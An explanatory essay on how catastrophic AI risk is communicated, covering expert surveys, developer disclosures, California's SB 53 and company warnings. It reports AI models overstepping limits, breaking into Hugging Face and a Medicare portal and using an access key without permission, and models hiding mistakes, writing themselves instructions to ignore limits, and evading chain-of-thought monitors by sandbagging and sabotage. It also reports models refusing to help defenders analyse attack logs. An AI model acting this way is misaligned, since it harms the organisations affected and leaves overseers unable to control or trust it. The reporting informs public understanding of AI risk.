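# Communicating catastrophic AI risk to the public: reassurance, alarm and informed consent

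## What is being communicated, and why it is hard

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence contributes to harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to civilisation. Existential AI risk is the part of that risk involving human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. The distinction matters whenever someone estimates the risk, because a pandemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential.

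Many of the scenarios people worry about involve either misuse or loss of control. In misuse, someone does harm deliberately and AI makes it easier. For example, a small group might ask an AI system how to make a virus more contagious, follow the instructions and release the result. In loss of control, nobody intends the harm. A company might put an AI system in charge of a large computer network, where it pursues a goal its makers never meant to give it and copies itself to outside machines, so that switching off the original no longer stops it. The two categories overlap in practice, since skill at breaking into computers would be as useful to a runaway system as to a criminal. AI could also do lasting damage more slowly, such as by concentrating power in a few hands, and some researchers count such damage as catastrophic too.

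### Four aims of a risk message

Risk communication means telling people about a danger so that they can judge it, act on it or decide whether to accept it. Communicators usually have at least one of four aims: to inform people accurately, to persuade them to change what they do or support, to calm them, or to get consent from those who will bear the risk, who must know what it is when they agree to it.

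A message can serve one of these aims and damage another. Suppose a developer announces that its new model passed every safety test, but leaves out that the tests covered only a fraction of what the model can do. The announcement may well calm people, but it informs them badly, and anyone who accepts the product because of it has agreed to a smaller risk than the one they face. A campaign poster with a mushroom cloud and a politician's phone number might persuade thousands of people to call, but leave them with no idea whether the danger is one in ten or one in a million. An accurate account does not secure consent either if it runs to 200 technical pages that almost nobody reads.

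### One finding in three versions

Writers can make the same finding sound alarming or reassuring while keeping every sentence close to the truth. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Researchers from the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, looking five years ahead. "Catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss,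 or intangible damage on a civilisational scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from each risk under two scenarios. If companies and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. If they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, the average was above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. For weapons and cyberattacks, the category closest to misuse, the average fell from 21% in the first scenario to 12% in the second. For misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, it fell by eight percentage points to 9%.

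Here is the result for weapons and cyberattacks, written three ways:

- Reassurance, a message meant to lower concern: "Experts expect affordable safeguards to cut the risk of an AI weapons or cyber catastrophe by about two-fifths."
- Alarm, a message meant to raise concern: "Experts see a one-in-five chance that AI weapons and cyberattacks will bring catastrophe by 2030, perhaps with more than a million dead."
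- Candour, which means stating what is known, what is unknown and what people are doing about it, whichever way that moves concern: "A panel of AI risk specialists put the chance of catastrophe from AI weapons or cyberattacks by 2030 at about 21% with no new safeguards, and 12% with affordable ones. They counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage. This is their judgment, and nobody has past catastrophes to check it against. The study did not test which safeguards would work."

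The reassuring version leaves out both the starting point and the 12% that remains. The alarming one leaves out the safeguards and focuses on deaths, although a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would also count. It also turns 21% into "one in five", and a change of number format can by itself change a reader's impression. The candid version is longer and duller, which is a real disadvantage with an audience that gives it ten seconds. A candid report also won't always be halfway between reassuring and alarming. It would have calmed most readers if the panel's answer had been 0.01%, and frightened them if it had been 60%.

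The universities' own publicity had the same problem. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) included the researchers' warning not to combine the separate percentages into one overall figure, because the categories overlap. Two days later, the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) quoted the study's co-author Michael Noetel on "at least a 10 per cent chance" of mass death, huge losses or democratic collapse. This is defensible as a minimum, since the chance of some catastrophe cannot be lower than the chance of the most likely one. But the experts never gave an overall figure, and a newspaper reader would have no way of knowing that.

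### Why a drug side effect is easier to explain

A leaflet in a box of painkillers can warn that 1 patient in 100 gets stomach pain because researchers gave the drug to a large group, recorded who fell ill and compared them with people who took a placebo. Nobody can run such a trial for an AI catastrophe. Records of smaller harms exist, and MIT Sloan mentions a tracker that links AI risks to over 1,400 incidents, but these records don't give the odds of a catastrophe that has never happened. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed more about risks with no historical base rate, such as misalignment, than about areas like cybercrime, where past cases can inform estimates.

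AI developers know the most about their systems, and they also sell them. Drug companies are in the same position, but a drug regulator can demand the trial data and keep a drug off the market until it is satisfied. Other safety-critical industries rely on mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, and Saeri and colleagues judge comparable mechanisms for AI to be "nascent or absent". This leaves a wide gap between what a developer knows about its systems and what outsiders can learn. Listeners may suspect that a developer's reassurance is a sales pitch. They may suspect the same of its warnings, because describing a product as dangerously powerful also makes it sound valuable.

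A patient can read a leaflet and refuse the drug, but nobody can opt out of an engineered pandemic by declining to use a chatbot. Even a perfect leaflet about AI risk would not give each reader a choice, which makes the ordinary idea of consent harder to apply. The Delphi panel rated AI users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave them moderate responsibility at most. It placed the heaviest responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. One panellist wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Members of the public who receive a warning can therefore do little about the danger directly, beyond pressing these more powerful groups to act.

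### What the experts' numbers mean

Experts also disagree, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. The largest body of older evidence is an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Each respondent saw one of three randomly assigned wordings of a question about the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". For the most general wording, the median answer was 5% and the mean, as given in the 2024 preprint, was 16.2%.

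Both averages are correct, and they differ because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. If five respondents answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 53%, the middle answer would be 5% and the mean would be 16.2%. A campaigner could truthfully quote one figure and a company the other.

The table compares that survey with the Delphi result and a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues also report. The tournament included superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

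| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | No date set | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, caused by human inability to control AI | No date set | Median 10% |
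| Delphi panel, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from AI weapons and cyberattacks | 2030 | Mean 21% |

The five figures in the last column are not all estimates of the same thing. The Delphi threshold is far lower than extinction, which by itself would raise the estimate, but its deadline is also much nearer, which would lower it. The fairest comparison is between the two tournament groups, whose estimates for the same outcome and date differ about eightfold. Individual estimates differ even more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at effectively zero.

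None of these percentages is a frequency. If a weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain on a hundred different days, anyone can count how many were wet. No such count is possible for extinction, and a century without it would be consistent with an estimate of 0.1% or of 50%. Saeri and colleagues say their own results "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

The beliefs also shift with the question. In the 2023 survey, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general. Among those asked only about an inability to control AI, 51% did, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely. This gap is small and may be partly chance, since different people answered the two questions. A much larger gap appeared in forecasts of when machines would outdo humans. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance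 in 2047 when the question was about every task, but not until 2116 when it was about every occupation.

Survey results also depend on who answers. The Delphi panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of them self-nominated, and Saeri and colleagues accept that such people may be more worried than AI experts at large. The 2023 survey is less open to this objection. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who led the survey, explains that about 15% of the researchers her team contacted took part, that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that the sample was not dominated by worried researchers, but it also means that some of the answers behind the 5% median came from people who said they had thought little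 about the subject.

Grace makes a modest case for listening anyway. For years people could claim that nobody who works in AI was worried, and the survey refutes that. Governments also rely on some view of the future whenever they speed up a technology or hold it back, and she prefers the stated guesses of thousands of informed people to the unstated guesses of a few officials. She treats the numbers as rough estimates that need more analysis, which seems about right. A 5% median supports saying that many AI researchers take this possibility seriously, but not that there is a one in twenty chance that AI will end humanity.

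Even the statement that researchers take catastrophic AI risk seriously needs other findings alongside it, and a headline has room for perhaps one of them. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. When Grace and colleagues asked about other people's concerns over future AI risks, 55% of those who answered attributed those concerns to misunderstandings of AI research either "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

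### Why the experts disagree

One explanation is that many AI experts have never studied the arguments about catastrophe. Field surveyed 111 of them and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves. Those in the other expect advanced AI to become an agent that develops drives towards self-preservation and control. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

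The evidence that ignorance is the main cause of the gap, and that teaching would therefore close much of it, is weak. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) traced disagreement about existential risk mainly to beliefs about causes and forecasts. They used language models to analyze the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, in episodes from 2018 to March 2026. The models matched optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises at which each pair diverged. On average, 40% of these root disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were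 about present facts and 11% were about values.

LeCun and Yampolskiy, one of the pairs, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI's abilities to grow gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that a system far more capable than people would eventually escape any control, and that nobody would get a second try. Both men are familiar with the subject, so a lack of knowledge cannot fully explain their disagreement.

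The podcast study has its own weaknesses. One host chose all the speakers, and language models both extracted the arguments and classified the disagreements. The models also had to infer over 40% of the value premises because speakers left them unstated, so the low share of disagreements attributed to values is less reliable than the other figures. But Koçak and colleagues point out that months of structured debate between opposing experts in an earlier project led to a similar diagnosis.

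If they are right, a communicator can tell the public something more useful than an average of 0% and 99%. The communicator can say in one sentence that experts are divided over whether AI will improve slowly enough for people to catch and correct its failures, and the public can then see which evidence would support either side.

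## What AI developers disclose about severe risks

Much of that evidence comes from AI companies, because developers can test a model before anyone else uses it. A developer might test whether an unreleased model can break into a practice network, or give it thousands of ordinary programming tasks and check whether it ever ignores its instructions. Outsiders mostly learn the results when the company publishes them.

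### From an internal test to a public page

A developer compares its test results with thresholds in its safety framework, a document that defines which abilities would be dangerous and which precautions each one requires. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, whose highest level for hacking ability is "Critical". OpenAI also has an internal Safety Advisory Group and a Safety and Security Committee, which review serious matters. So the company that built the model also sets the threshold, tests the model against it, judges the result and reports it.

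The main public document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 is 232 pages long, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. A risk report makes an overall argument about how dangerous a model is. Anthropic wrote one about the chance that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work people gave it, and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". The report appeared on 10 February 2026, at least four days after the model's *System Card* (2026).

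Companies write incident reports when something goes wrong and blog posts for news that fits nowhere else. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, announced that the company had restarted a large training run on 28 August after a pause for new safety and security requirements, and that it was still holding back some smaller runs.

Until September 2026, OpenAI had no fixed rule for publishing incidents. It conceded that its disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal (IT-Online, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*, 2026). On 16 September it published six incidents and announced a new process (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Any employee can now flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams review it. The deadlines are six business days for cases that are ready to publish, 12 for those that need a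 minor investigation, and longer for complex ones, particularly those involving third parties (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*).

OpenAI says it will give priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These criteria suit researchers better than the public, because another case of a familiar failure teaches researchers little, but anyone trying to judge the risk needs to know how often it happens. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CBS News that the process was a step in the right direction but "remains internal and voluntary" (*OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*).

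### What two readers could learn about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The system card opens with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point list short enough for anyone to read.

OpenAI's first point is that Astra has reached the Critical level for hacking. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The company then describes its stronger protections. In four other points, it says Astra is harder to trick into breaking its rules than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as better aligned, more careful in browsing and office work, and safer when users make high-risk requests. OpenAI also says it now monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools on a customer's behalf.

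OpenAI's monitors check a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem, for signs of misbehaviour. Astra has more control over these notes than Sol had and is less likely to reveal misbehaviour in them. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

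A lay reader would probably conclude that Astra is a powerful hacking tool, safer than the last model in most ways and somewhat harder to monitor. This is a fair summary of the page. But the meaning of "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" depends on how well aligned Sol was, and the overview doesn't mention that Sol was one of the models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test in July. OpenAI (2026) had itself announced the break-in. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks for that test, so the result doesn't straightforwardly show how the public version of Sol behaves. Even so, a reader who knew about the break-in would find the phrase less reassuring.

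A specialist could get more out of the same page, mostly by noticing which questions to ask. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. It gives no count for either model, so the drop could be from 1,000 flags to 500 or from ten to five. If the flags came from monitors that read the chain of thought, part of the drop might only mean that Astra writes less down. The specialist would also see that point five weakens the good news elsewhere, since reassuring test results are less conclusive if a model can underperform undetected. OpenAI replies that this mostly happened when researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that its alignment tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on the kind of testing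 that is in doubt. OpenAI accepts that researchers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

Neither reader could work out how likely a catastrophe is. "Critical" describes what the model can do, and the overview doesn't estimate the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The experts on the Delphi panel at least gave percentages with and without safeguards.

Anthropic rates the risk from its models in words, without giving probabilities. It wrote in the *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) that the model poses "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". In the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), it described the model largely by comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low. Readers cannot tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million. For a catastrophe that would kill a million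 people, the first probability implies 1,000 expected deaths and the second implies one.

Specialists want the long version as well. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in his newsletter, called OpenAI's card for an earlier model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's "giant doorstops". To satisfy both audiences, a developer has to publish both kinds of document and include the worst findings in the short one. The Astra overview does fairly well by that standard, since OpenAI put the monitoring problem on the first page.

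Most people will see only a headline. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* has a reassuring title, but a line below it warns that the model could hide its reasoning from internal monitors. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* led with the monitoring problem and called the safety disclosures more consequential than the gains in ability. OpenAI (2026) has also revised the card since launch. On 22 September it corrected the scores on a health test and noted that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and a week later it added an appendix on a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

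### What the law requires

California was the first American state to require some of these disclosures. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

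The law sets a much lower bar for catastrophe than the Delphi study did. It counts a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control. The text, in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), imposes these main duties:

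- **Safety framework.** Large developers must publish one, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.
- **Transparency report.** Large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators, no later than the day they release a new model. A system card can serve as this report.
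- **Incident report.** Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.
- **Honesty.** Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

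The public sees only the first two kinds of document. Developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual report, which may show how many incidents it reviewed but not which companies were involved.

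The definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the Hugging Face break-in, so anyone arguing that California's 15-day limit applied would have to rely on the deception clause. The law also does not require a developer to warn the organisation whose computers its model has entered.

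Earlier, tougher drafts included public disclosure of the internal-use assessments, whistleblower protection for contractors and a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to California Legislature staff. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the honesty rule encourages companies to stay silent, because lawyers may prefer a company to say nothing about catastrophic risk if it can get into trouble for a misleading statement. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, which remain optional, but less so for system cards, because large developers have to publish their risk assessments anyway. The rule had also been in effect for eight months when OpenAI published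 its frank paragraph on monitoring.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 2025 version of the bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident, a much shorter limit than California's, as MultiState noted in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Developers can also sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Signatories send their full safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office and must publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

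### Measuring candour by delay

Outsiders can often work out how long a company waited to disclose an incident, though they can rarely tell what it left out of a document. The table shows these delays for incidents from 2026. The Hugging Face dates come mainly from Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The Medicare dates come from emails tabled in the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery dates for three of the six incidents that OpenAI published together in September. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers the Anthropic case.

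| Incident | Date of event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Days from discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Weekend of 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 1 |
| OpenAI model breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, by the prime minister | At least 42 |
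| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | Not given | Not given | 30 July | Unknown |
| OpenAI model uses an access key without permission | Not given | 25 May | Not given | 16 September | 114 |
| OpenAI models write notes telling themselves to hide mistakes | During training | 9 July | Internal | 16 September | 69 |
| OpenAI model writes itself instructions to ignore its limits | Not given | 9 August | Internal | 16 September | 38 |

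The Hugging Face figure makes OpenAI look better than it should. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, without knowing whose it was. OpenAI contacted the company about the attack that day, apparently unaware that its own models were responsible, and realised four days later that they were. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the attack, which is fairer to Hugging Face but treats slow detection as concealment. The slow detection was also a failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had earlier hints of trouble.

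OpenAI issued its first statements quickly, but they gave little detail. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a detailed reconstruction of the attack, while OpenAI had added an update of seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. Among its findings were that the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and had read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That window would leave out warning signs from several weeks before the attack, so outsiders still depend on OpenAI's account of them.

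In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the breach for at least four weeks before it told anyone in Australia. It then emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email about a day and a half later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, not OpenAI, announced the breach, as Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. OpenAI published its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), five days later.

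Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had waited because "we wanted to understand more of the facts". He also admitted that this was the wrong choice, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Despite the wait, the notice was inaccurate. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement less than three weeks later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, as IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) shows.

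Hugging Face, by contrast, published early and corrected itself later. In its first notice, it described access to limited internal data and said it was still checking the effects on customers. Over the next two weeks it added findings about customer content, changed its account of how long the attack had lasted and withdrew a mistaken claim about which outside parties were involved. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, thinks the first notice had the right level of certainty, and the Medicare case supports his view. OpenAI has since changed its policy. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

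### When secrecy protects people

Some details are dangerous to publish. If a developer found questions that reliably got its model to explain how to make a virus more contagious, printing them in a system card would help attackers. So would describing a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet. California's law lets developers redact published documents to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Without such an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a developer removed something for safety or for commercial reasons.

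Security is a good reason to withhold a method, but rarely a reason to hide an incident. In the Hugging Face case, for example, OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July and said it had reported the software flaw to the product's maker, but it described the product only in general terms. It named the product a week later. In the meantime, the public knew about the incident, but attackers had less information about the flaw.

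In the Medicare case, security was a reason to send a private warning sooner, because anyone else who found the weakness could have exploited it until Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach. Security was also a reason to delay the public announcement until then, because publicity could have drawn other attackers to the portal while it was still vulnerable. That reason was weaker over the next eight days, although staff were still checking their logs. The tabled messages show that the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent, so the agency also wanted to control the timing.

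In at least three of the six cases that OpenAI published on 16 September, models acted outside the company's own systems. One model used an exposed access key without permission, and others uploaded files to public hosting services. The delay in publishing seems to have had more to do with OpenAI's practice of collecting cases to publish in batches, reported by Financial Express, than with the need to warn the key's owner before telling the public. OpenAI has now promised to publish cases sooner, even before it has fully fixed the behaviour.

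Controls on dangerous information can also hinder people who need it for defence. Tom's Hardware reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyze its attack logs, two Anthropic models refused to help because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used a Chinese model without those restrictions.

### Employees who want to speak

Staff may know what a company has left out of its disclosures. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to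 punish staff who go public after other routes have failed.

SB 53 bars AI developers from retaliating against a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Developers also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

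But "covered" means employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which the new law preserves for reports that a developer has violated its rules. An earlier version of the bill included contractors, but the version that passed did not. The new protection also applies only to reports made to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, so it does not cover someone who takes the same concern to a journalist. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who wanted the public to hear that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, quit in September 2026.

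## Whether a warning from the maker can be believed

In his resignation post, Coxon insisted that the people building AI are sincere when they say they fear it, and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that a warning can be both sincere and a sales pitch. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon left, and OpenAI has also warned of disaster while building more powerful models. If an aircraft maker said its next plane might kill everyone on the ground and kept building it, people would reasonably question whether the warning was sincere.

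### What the companies said in 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human help. Anthropic said this could make it harder for people to keep control, and that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. But Anthropic would pause only if no competitor used the time to get ahead. Days later, OpenAI predicted that self-improving AI would arrive by March 2028, treated this as a goal, and suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary. According to Daily Sabah, both companies had just filed preliminary applications to go public and were releasing new models every four to six weeks.

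Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, days after Coxon resigned. He argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step.

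Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reported. Neither man proposed stopping. Altman wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). That promise is hard to check because nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast development could go.

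Both companies returned to the subject on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt the development of dangerous models, and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities (The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*). Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) pointed out that eleven weeks had passed since the September essay without any new law.

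### They may simply mean it

Amodei assumes that somebody will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the odds of disaster are not fixed but depend on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models, and that a careful company near the front can get its rivals to copy it. For example, he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Someone who believed all this would both build AI and warn about it, so doing both can look hypocritical but is consistent with sincerity.

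Warnings from the companies' staff are better evidence than those from their chief executives. More than two dozen sources told Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their most capable internal models could be released safely, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. An anonymous employee gains little by saying this and could be fired for it. Some people with no model to sell are also worried. After METR reported in November on how much AI was speeding up AI research, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made 2027 his baseline for an explosive acceleration, and the researcher Paul Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover" within 6–12 months (Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*).

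Sincere people can be wrong, and it is easier to believe something when your salary depends on it. Amodei's argument would also excuse almost any pace of development, since every company can point to a less careful rival. Some critics who share his fear think he is too reassuring. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk "very small" would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

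### Danger may sell

Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks AI companies' warnings help to sell AI, even if the people who issue them are sincere and don't intend this. The companies have raised enormous sums, and their investors and customers have to believe that the product is extraordinarily powerful. A technology that could end civilisation also sounds capable of routine work such as answering office email.

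Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, does accuse the companies of bad faith. He told Daily Sabah that talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing" aimed at the public backlash against AI. In remarks published by Outlook Business, he said Anthropic wanted people "to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take". Marcus describes a sales pitch in which the offer to slow down makes the company look responsible, while in the one Serazio describes, the danger makes the product look powerful.

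Critics often point to the timing of warnings. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the programmer's blog Tech Trenches, lists warnings made close to a product launch or a share sale, including Anthropic's June essay, published three days after the company's confidential filing. Closeness to a launch proves very little, because a company that releases a model every six weeks is never more than three weeks from a launch. Share filings are rarer, so the June coincidence is more suspicious. The November essay fits the criticism less well, because Anthropic had already sold its shares, although it still had an interest in their price.

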